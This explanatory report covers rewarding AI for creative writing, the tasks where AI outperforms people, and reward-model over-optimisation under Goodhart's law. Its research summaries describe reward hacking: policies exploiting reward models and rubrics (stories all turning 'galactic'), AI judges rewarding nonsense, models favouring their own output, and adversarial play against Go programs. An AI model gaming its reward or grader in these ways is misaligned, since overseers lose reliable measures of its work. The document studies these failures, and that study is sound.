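Some writing can be tested by measuring its effects. If half the customers who follow a set of assembly instructions put the shelf in upside down, the instructions are bad, regardless of what anyone thinks of the prose. Researchers can also count how many people change their minds after reading a persuasive text. No similar measurement shows whether a short story is good, because that depends on readers' judgement, and readers disagree. Before anyone can claim that a machine writes better than people, or train one to do so, they have to choose whose judgement to use.

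### Turning readers' choices into a reward

Developers usually show people two texts written for the same prompt and ask which is better, because one person's 6 out of 10 may be another's 8. They then turn the choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each text gets a score $r$, and the chance that a reader prefers text A to text B depends on the difference:

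$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by 1 point, and 95% if A leads by 3 points.

A reward model is a learned model that takes a text and predicts its score. Each training example is a pair of texts and a person's choice between them. Training raises the score of the chosen text and lowers the score of the other, and the change is larger when the model's prediction was more wrong. For example, the change is proportional to 0.1 if the model gave the chosen text a 90% chance of being chosen, and to 0.9 if it gave that text only a 10% chance.

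Reinforcement learning then works as it does for mathematics, except that the reward comes from a prediction of someone's opinion instead of a verifier. For example, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote 16 stories for each prompt and a reward model scored them.

Only differences between scores matter in the formula, so the scale has no top and no point on it marks the level of the best human writer. People can also choose the better of two stories without being able to write a better one themselves. So training can, in principle, produce writing better than anything its raters could have written. But the reward model has learned only from texts that people compared, so its scores for very different texts are guesses.

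The formula also obscures disagreement among readers. If 60% prefer plain prose and 40% prefer ornate prose, the plain text scores about 0.4 higher, and a policy that maximises the score will write plain prose every time. Now suppose a third of readers rank three stories A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, and the best fit rates all three stories as equal, although every reader has a clear favourite.

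Reward models are still mediocre at predicting which story people will like. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,133 sets of four stories, where random guessing would pick the preferred story 25% of the time. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, picked it 66.3% of the time, and several purpose-built reward models did worse than random. The existing models also tended to favour AI stories over human ones. A new reward model, trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories, reached 75.0%. The test may slightly overstate language models' accuracy, because in most cases four language models chose the preferred story by vote and people then checked it.

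*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, used a more demanding group of readers: professional screenwriters, who judged over 4,000 pairs of stories. The resulting reward model agreed with human judgements 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. It's hard to tell how much of the other 32% is due to flaws in the model. If screenwriters split 70 to 30 on a typical pair, even a perfect model would predict only 70% of their individual choices.

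### Scoring against a checklist

Developers can also write down what they want in a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "the dialogue sounds natural". A language model acting as the judge reads the prompt, the story and the rubric, and returns a score that serves as the reward. People can read a rubric and correct it, which they can't easily do with a reward model. But Baldo and colleagues point out that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, while a reward model can pick up qualities that nobody managed to put into words.

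A fixed rubric is also easy to exploit. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on one, and its score rose almost to the maximum. Over the same period, its stories did not consistently improve when compared with those of the original model.

### A contest with trained writers

The most careful comparison of AI with skilled human writers, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), used neither kind of reward. The researchers asked 28 writers from leading American fine-arts (MFA) programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux. Three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) did the same task.

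The models first worked from a prompt with the same instructions the writers had. For 30 of the authors, the researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) separately on each author's complete works. Readers saw one human passage and one AI passage without knowing which was which, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

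The table gives the results as odds ratios. A number above 1 means readers favoured the AI passage, and a number below 1 means they favoured the human one.

| Readers | Judging | AI with a prompt only | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained writers | writing quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| MFA-trained writers | closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General readers | writing quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |
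| General readers | closeness to the author's style | 1.06 (no clear difference) | 16.65 |

These ratios make the leads look larger than they are. For the odds ratio of 8.16, the study's estimate is that the fine-tuned model won 74% of pairs, which is just under three wins for every loss, not eight. The ratio divides the AI's odds of winning (0.74/0.26, or about 2.85) by the human's odds (0.26/0.74, or about 0.35), so it is roughly the square of the AI's odds. On writing quality, the fine-tuned model won an estimated 58% of pairs with the MFA-trained readers and 70% with the general readers.

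In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), expert judges preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases when the AI had only a prompt. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI text in 62%.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing habits that experts dislike. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The prompted passages that Pangram scored as most AI-like did worst with the MFA-trained readers, and stylistic features, mainly clichés, accounted for about 16% of that penalty. The general readers didn't mark such passages down. The training and writing cost a median of $81 per author.

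The winning system was trained to imitate, and was not rewarded for readers' approval. It beat talented writers aged 25 to 35 by copying authors reputed to be better than them. Nobody compared its passages with the authors' own, so the contest can't show that it wrote better than the people it copied. The task may also have favoured the system, because novelists don't do their best work when imitating someone else for 450 words, and a passage that short doesn't have to sustain a plot. But the result rules out the idea that experts can always recognise machine prose and will always like it less.

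### How little readers agree

Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured how often readers agreed with one another, with a statistic called kappa. It is 0 when readers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If readers chose each text equally often, a kappa of 0.08 would mean that two readers agreed 54% of the time, and a kappa of 0.41 would mean that they agreed about 70% of the time.

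General readers agreed with one another less about the quality of the prompted passages (kappa of 0.08) than MFA-trained readers did (0.41). For the fine-tuned passages, the figures were 0.12 and 0.67. The general readers as a group clearly leaned towards the AI, but one reader's choice barely predicted another's. A reward model trained on such choices can learn only the small part of their taste that they share.

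That shared part may be mostly clarity. Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked a separate group of 131 lay judges to explain their choices. These judges talked about flow and organisation, and often said a passage was easier to follow. The experts wrote about narrative voice, the inner lives of characters, imagery and syntax. Training a policy on the lay judges' approval would therefore reward clarity much more than subtlety.

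### Ordinary stories and false labels

A larger study used ordinary short stories rather than imitations of famous authors. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published it in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. Their 1,682 participants rated stories from a set of six, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). Weisberg has suggested that AI stories are easier to process because they state their themes outright.

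With so many readers, chance differences between them can't explain much of the gap. The small number of stories is a bigger problem, because one dull human story out of three could produce a difference of this size. The study is therefore better evidence about these six stories than about human and machine writing in general.

Sears and Weisberg also told each participant that a person or an AI had written the story, sometimes falsely. Readers rated stories higher when they believed a person had written them, and *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) also reports this. In follow-up experiments that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes, participants read one story of each kind and picked out the human author between about 40% and 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Experience with AI systems helped them, but familiarity with fiction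 didn't.

The effect of an AI label on readers' judgement is one of the firmest findings in this field. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants, in which the label lowered ratings of poems and stories across many styles and subjects. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that the penalty persisted even when researchers tried to reduce it. Appel, Malecki and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which readers felt less drawn into stories set in the present day when the label named an AI rather than a human as the author. Language models acting as judges have the same bias. In *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, 556 people and a panel of language models chose which of two texts better captured a given style,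 and both groups judged the same text differently when the researchers swapped the labels.

This limits what training can achieve, because part of what readers value isn't in the text. A reward model given only the text can't measure that part, and improving the policy won't add it. An AI system could earn that part of a reader's approval only if the reader didn't know that an AI wrote the story.

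### When the judge likes nonsense

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to judge writing. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how well OpenAI's models do this. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* reported his results in March 2026. Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly strange versions by adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10.

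The models consistently rated the nonsense above the plain text. One highly rated passage included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The effect appeared in every version from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, even with reasoning switched on. After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which made him suspect that OpenAI had taught it to recognise them. If so, the training would correct its ratings of those phrases but not its general preference for this kind of nonsense.

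Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, replied that people may not be so different. He may be right, since plenty of readers admire prose they can't follow. But this weakness matters more in training than when a critic reviews a single book, because the policy writes thousands of stories for the same judge and training reinforces whatever scores well. If strings of impressive words score well, the policy will probably learn to write them.

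Judges can also undervalue good writing. Li, Jin and colleagues (*Aligning Autoresearch*, October 2026) removed one section, such as the introduction, from high-quality computer science papers and had language models write a replacement. Two leading models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then compared the replacements with the originals and chose the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judges used rubrics generated by GPT-5.6, they chose the AI version every time.

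The rubrics explain part of this. They listed the claims and results each section had to mention, so a section that summarised the whole paper scored well, while the human author's section lost points for deliberate omissions. However, the researchers at Meta assumed the published section was better without having independent readers check. The contest with MFA-trained writers shows that this assumption can be wrong, although the model's 100% win rate is hard to explain by quality alone.

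### Attempts at repair

Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write stories with a reward model as its only guide, and did not repair the reward. The reward kept rising over 200 steps of training, but the model's score on a separate creative writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

A story set in space may be good, but the reward model scored each story separately, so its scores couldn't reflect that the last thousand were also set in space. A person who reads only one pair of stories can't see the repetition either, so more ratings of this type wouldn't necessarily help.

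Their repair changes the reward while training runs. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent outputs along with their scores, looks for a bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage, and can add one new penalty to a list. Each story's reward is then

$$r = r_{\text{model}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply})$$

The method removes a penalty from the list once the policy stops triggering it. With this method, the benchmark result peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, even though the reward model's score was lower than before. The benchmark also uses a language model as judge, so the gain doesn't prove that people would like the stories more.

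Motwani and colleagues keep the rubric but introduce its criteria one at a time. A fixed copy of the starting model compares the policy's stories in pairs, and each story's reward is the share of the others that it beats. After every 100 steps, they add a new criterion and give it half the total weight, while the older ones split the other half equally. When they add the fourth criterion, it counts for 50% and the first three for about 17% each. The reward has therefore changed by the time the policy has learned to exploit one criterion.

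Training this way kept improving the stories for more than 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred them to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons. On a fiction benchmark, the trained model beat the starting model 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained with a fixed rubric. The starting model had only 4 billion parameters, so this was a large improvement over a weak baseline.

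The Meta researchers use published writing to correct the judge. They collect passages by expert authors and have a model write competing versions. Another model revises the instructions for generating rubrics until the human versions score as far above the AI versions as possible. In a first test on a few papers, this raised the average human score from 3.4 to 5.0 and cut the AI score from 7.6 to 2.7. They then train the writing model on the new rubrics, look for new ways the human versions are better, and repeat.

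For stories, the researchers used public-domain books and set the human author's score at 10. One round of training raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score from 2.8 to 8.2. The best general-purpose model tested, Claude 5 Opus, scored 6.8. In a small blind comparison, the researchers themselves preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained version's by 19 to 1. For Wikipedia articles, training raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers think the judge they used in training was too weak to tell good articles from bad.

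The paper argues that ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to produce superhuman writing once the reward is right, but it isn't obvious that its method would achieve this. On one early rubric for academic papers, the trained model scored 11.3, above the human score of 10. The next round was a search for a new rubric on which the human authors would score higher. A judge built to rank expert writing first can help a model catch up with experts, but a text better than theirs would count as a flaw in the rubric.

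### What "superhuman writing" could mean

If the public is the judge, developers can train for superhuman writing now. They can collect millions of choices cheaply, and general readers judging quality already preferred passages by 2024 models to passages by MFA-trained writers. By those readers' votes, the models were superhuman compared with those writers on passages of up to 450 words, but none of these studies tested a whole novel. Training harder for the same votes might also produce more "galactic" stories, because readers compare only one pair at a time.

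Training for experts' approval is possible but harder. Experts agree with one another more than members of the public do, which gives a reward model more to learn, but their time is expensive, and 4,000 pairs is a small amount of data. Published work by great authors is a cheaper substitute, and training on it was enough to win most of the experts' votes in the contest with MFA-trained writers. But to clearly surpass the best authors, training would need experts who could still tell which of two machine-written texts was better. Many of the 21 writers Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed afterwards said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing.

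Nobody can train a model directly to produce writing that readers will still value in fifty years, because the feedback would come far too late. A developer could instead train a reward model on old books to predict which novels from the 1970s people still read. But publishers, schools and luck also affected which books lasted. The reward model would favour new books that resemble the ones that lasted, although some of those may have lasted because they were unlike anything else at the time. The developer would have to wait until the 2070s to find out whether the model's predictions about new books were right.

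## Which other tasks AI does better than people, and which it does not

Chess, driving and short stories give a learning system very different things to train on. The four differences that most help predict how it will do at other tasks are whether someone can score an attempt easily and reliably, how soon the score arrives, whether the system has an accurate simulator or plenty of data to practise on, and how long one attempt lasts.

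The time needed for scoring can alone determine whether training is practical. If a system needs a million scored attempts, a program that checks one per second would finish in about 12 days. An expert who spends an hour on each and works 2,000 hours a year would need 500 years.

Long attempts cause a different problem, which is that a single final score doesn't show which decisions were bad when an agent has made 300 of them over a two-week project. Yang and colleagues point out that human evaluation also gets more expensive as the number of steps grows. They also say that even a reliable score has limited value if the model keeps meeting familiar problems. The model also needs a supply of new tasks and a way to judge each result.

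| Task | Cheap, reliable score | Feedback arrives in | Material for practice | One attempt lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | yes, the rules decide | minutes | exact simulator | minutes |
| Proving a stated theorem | yes, with a proof checker | seconds to hours | many solved and unsolved problems | minutes to months |
| Breaking into a test network | yes, the attacker gets in or doesn't | hours | as many test networks as people build | hours |
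| Driving | for crashes, but not for good manners | seconds to minutes | recordings and imperfect simulators | minutes |
| Short stories | no, readers disagree | minutes | a great deal of text | minutes |
| Freelance projects | no, a client has to judge | days | few complete records | hours to weeks |
| Research in an office | no | weeks or months | few complete records | days to months |
| Housework by robot | partly | seconds to minutes | little data, poor simulation of touch | minutes |

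### Mathematics

Experts can take months to check a difficult proof by hand. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is precise enough for a computer to check every step, so a system that writes proofs in Lean can quickly detect its mistakes.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from across mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model completely solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, which is 6% of those posed. It solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. No mathematician had solved these problems, and each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, very roughly $100 to $1,000. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

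Later that month, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The idea is that waves can focus very sharply, but only briefly, so focusing is much weaker at a typical moment than at the worst one. Three mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. Yang Liang of the Chinese site DoNews reported in *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (2026) that the model produced a proof for every dimension on October 18, and that a Lean version followed the next day. The key step was a new auxiliary differential equation. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle in every direction. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

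On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out, and it was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the Lean code, which is about 17 million lines long. A person reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to read 250,000 pages.

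Checking the code took about a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the steps. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the accepted statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

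*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open math problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. No earlier year had more than four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which refute a general claim with a single exception, made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

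AI is therefore superhuman at finding proofs for precisely stated problems, even compared with the whole profession, though Alpöge and others guided some of the work. It is less good at explaining the proofs. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards such a proof for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, with irrelevant citations and key claims scattered through the text. A proof checker tests only whether a proof is correct, so training with one does not reward clear writing.

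### Computer security

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into a small, weakly defended practice network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. On December 1, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run, without human help. This network had stronger security than the one in April, and its builders hadn't deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed to break into it every time.

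GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to hack a network, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%. The conditions also helped the model, because its cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. Progress since April has been very fast, but calling the result superhuman would require comparing it with skilled human attackers under the same conditions.

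Evidence from outside the test networks is more mixed. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, published in August 2026, counted newly disclosed security flaws. For cURL and OpenSSL, two pieces of software that much of the internet relies on, most of the additional flaws disclosed in 2026 were credited to AI. For Firefox and Microsoft products, flaws credited to AI made up only a small share of the increase. The number of flaws attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly than the number of known flaws.

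### Freelance and office work

A proof checker can't judge work such as an architect's drawing for a client. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

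Two equally good professionals doing the same projects would each win half the time if judges never declared a tie. By that rough standard, Fable 5.2 is below professional level but no longer far below it. Nobody can tell beforehand which projects will be among the 59% that fall short, which is still a problem for clients.

A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is also evidence against the simplest reading of the table, that weak feedback prevents AI from succeeding at a task. The rise may be partly because many projects have parts that a machine can check, such as whether a game runs or a spreadsheet adds up. Skills learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to the rest.

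Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set a stricter test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but research can earn most of the marks and still be unusable, for instance if only its main conclusion is wrong. The models did best at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

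Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the 17-point gap between them came from something the benchmarks don't measure. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A benchmark question usually has only one finding to reach, so a model doesn't have to decide which of several matters.

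The models also preferred their own output to better human work, much as language models do when they judge prose. So using them as graders in training would reward the habits to which Epoch's staff gave lower scores.

### Robots

Physical robots have to practise in real time. If loading a dishwasher takes five minutes, a million attempts would take one robot nine and a half years, running nonstop. Simulation is faster, but friction, wet plates and folded cloth are hard to simulate accurately.

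The best results therefore come from physical tasks that people can simulate well and score with a number. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained a drone in a simulator that they had corrected with measurements from real flights. The drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Dharna and colleagues list other physical systems controlled by reinforcement learning, including plasma in fusion reactors and balloons in the upper atmosphere.

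Robots have progressed more slowly at housework. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed that a robot running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not trained in, though it didn't always succeed. An ordinary adult does this easily. Robots have probably improved a good deal since then, so the demonstration is better evidence of why the task is hard than of what the best robots can do at the end of 2026.

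The human standard is also higher here than in chess. Goldfeder and colleagues explain this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are hard for computers, and vice versa. People evolved to be good at moving around and handling objects because their survival depended on it, but they faced no such pressure to play chess well. A robot therefore has to be much better at housework than a program has to be at chess to surpass people.

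### Unfamiliar tasks

All these results could come from training on the same task or a similar one. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test meant to measure how well a system learns something new. The player enters a small game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%.

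By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. These scores are hard to reconcile with the view that such models can only repeat what they have seen, because each game in the test has its own rules to discover.

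However, the result is limited as evidence about learning. Engineers added about 30 points by adapting the setup, the software that presents the game to the model and carries out its moves. Developers also had eight months to train their models on similar games, and it is difficult to tell from outside how much of the rise came from that. People can solve every game, so a score of 100% means that the model matched people, not that it outperformed them. A fairer test of unfamiliar tasks would use a type of puzzle that no developer had seen, with a fixed setup and no time to prepare.

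### Strong on average, weak against strange play

Even a system that beats every champion may have weaknesses that champions never find. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. Their program was so weak at normal Go that amateurs could beat it, but it won most of its games against KataGo by steering them into odd positions that KataGo badly misjudged. A human player later learned the same trick and used it to beat top programs.

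Self-play gives little protection against this, because a program that never plays strange moves seldom meets strange positions when it plays itself. Suppose KataGo misjudges one position in a million. This hardly affects its win rate in ordinary games, but an opponent who can reach such a position on purpose will win nearly every time. Training on known tricks helps against those tricks, but researchers have found new ones.

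How much this matters depends on whether an opponent chooses the situations the system faces. Open problems in mathematics aren't designed to exploit a model's weaknesses, and a proof checker would catch the mistake anyway. But people will search for weaknesses in an AI system that guards a network or screens payments for fraud, so its average performance is a poor guide to how it will do against them.

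### One general learner or many specialists

If every task needs its own training effort, AI could become superhuman at any particular task, but only one task at a time and only where someone thought it worth the effort. If one general system can learn them all, progress on tasks whose results can be checked could bring progress on many others.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system that spreads finite resources over more tasks has less for each. They see the same pressure in biology, where an organism that copes with many environments is seldom the best adapted to any of them, and in markets, where customers drop products that perform worse than specialised rivals.

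Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain can learn any computable task, given enough time, memory and data, though nobody expects one system to be best at all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

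As with the no-free-lunch theorem, though, the disadvantage of spreading resources across many tasks depends on how much the useful problems have in common. A model that learns to plan, read carefully and find its own mistakes can use those same skills for a proof, a contract or a piece of software.

Most results from before about 2020 favour AI systems specialised for one task. DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each board game, and AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins. Driving still seems to fit this pattern, since the best-documented safety record belongs to a service built only for driving.

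The results from 2026 favour the general learner much more, at least for work on a computer. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest network, got the first perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and did a fair part of Epoch's office work. The October proofs covered most broad areas of mathematics, and Torres cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that most of them came from a single prompt. Building a specialist system for each area would have taken much more work.

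The Riemann hypothesis does not clearly support either view. The same *Quanta* report contrasts the October results with Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. Claude is a general model, but this problem still took special effort from an expert.

One system can also combine many separate training efforts. Dharna and colleagues note that developers use reinforcement learning to teach general models particular skills, such as mathematics and coding. Each skill may have needed its own rewards, though users see a single system that is good at both. In 2026, AI produced superhuman proofs, but its research work was below an employee's standard. One would expect such uneven results if general training provides broad ability and systems become strongest at tasks where the rewards were good.

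A developer could test how far skills carry over by giving a general model more reinforcement learning on mathematics alone and measuring how well it does office work before and after. A large improvement would support the idea that learning in one field carries over to others. If its office work hardly changed, each field would probably need its own rewards.

Even then, people might not have to build those rewards one by one. Yang and colleagues describe an idealised training loop in which the system invents new tasks and environments for itself and the rewards develop along with it. They warn that the parts of such a loop can adapt to one another while performance by any independent measure stalls or gets worse.

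## What harder optimisation does when the objective is only a proxy

Go and theorem proving are unusual because the score a system trains on measures almost exactly what people want from it. For most other work, developers have to train on a proxy, an objective that stands in for what people want but may not always match it. A reward model's score is a proxy for good writing, and passing a set of tests is a proxy for software that works. More training usually raises the proxy score, but performance on the real task may stop improving or get worse.

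Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in the 1970s. In its usual wording, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, exam results may be a fair guide to a school's teaching until the school's funding depends on them and teachers drop whatever isn't on the exam.

### Selecting for error

In the simplest case, the proxy is the true value $V$ plus an error $E$:

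$$\text{proxy} = V + E$$

Suppose a language model writes many answers to a question and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. An answer can score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the winner has usually benefited from both. If $V$ and $E$ are independent and each follows a bell curve around zero, an answer with score $s$ has an average true value of

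$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If value and error are equally spread out, half of a high score is error. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the best of 10 answers scores about 2.2 and is worth 1.1, while the best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and is worth 2.3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that harder selection always helps under these assumptions. The winner is worth less than its score suggests, but it is still better than the winner from a smaller group.

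This changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are more common than they would be under a bell curve. Suppose the reward model is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000, and the values of those answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining answer has an average true value of 0, but it contains a phrase that the reward model overrates, so it scores 10.

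| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The phrase rarely appears among 10 answers but almost always appears among 10,000. An answer containing it always wins, so the winner among 10,000 is almost always no better than an answer picked at random. If answers with the phrase were also worse than average, the winner would be worse than a random pick. A reward model that is right 99.9% of the time can therefore be a good guide for mild selection but useless for strong selection.

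Some errors in a proxy are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every output's score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so selecting the highest score still selects the best output. An error matters when it raises the scores of some outputs relative to others, and it matters most when a strong optimiser can find those outputs.

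### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured this effect in language models. Asking people to judge enough outputs would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. They could score every output with both the large model and the smaller one and see where the scores diverged.

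They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the language model's outputs and those of the starting model. If the system writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the true reward closely followed

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here $a$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the true reward peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000 lowers it to 0.66. At $d = 4$, which would take about 24 million answers, the true reward is back to zero, so the chosen answer is no better than the first one the model would have written. The proxy score keeps rising throughout.

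Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Errors that follow a bell curve can't explain why the true reward falls. The researchers think the main cause is that optimisation produces outputs unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length long after it stops helping.

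For reinforcement learning, the curve was

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The logarithm grows slowly, so the decline comes later on this scale. With the same $a$ and $b$, the peak would be at $d \approx 20$ instead of 2. But reinforcement learning also moves the model much farther from its starting point for the same gain, so the later peak doesn't make it ten times safer. When the researchers compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results were more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

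Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. The size of the language model made little difference. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter model because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable system necessarily exploits a proxy more. However, the researchers tried only two sizes and thought neither model was capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model.

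### What later work has changed

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, but the basic pattern has held up since. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Correcting for response length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

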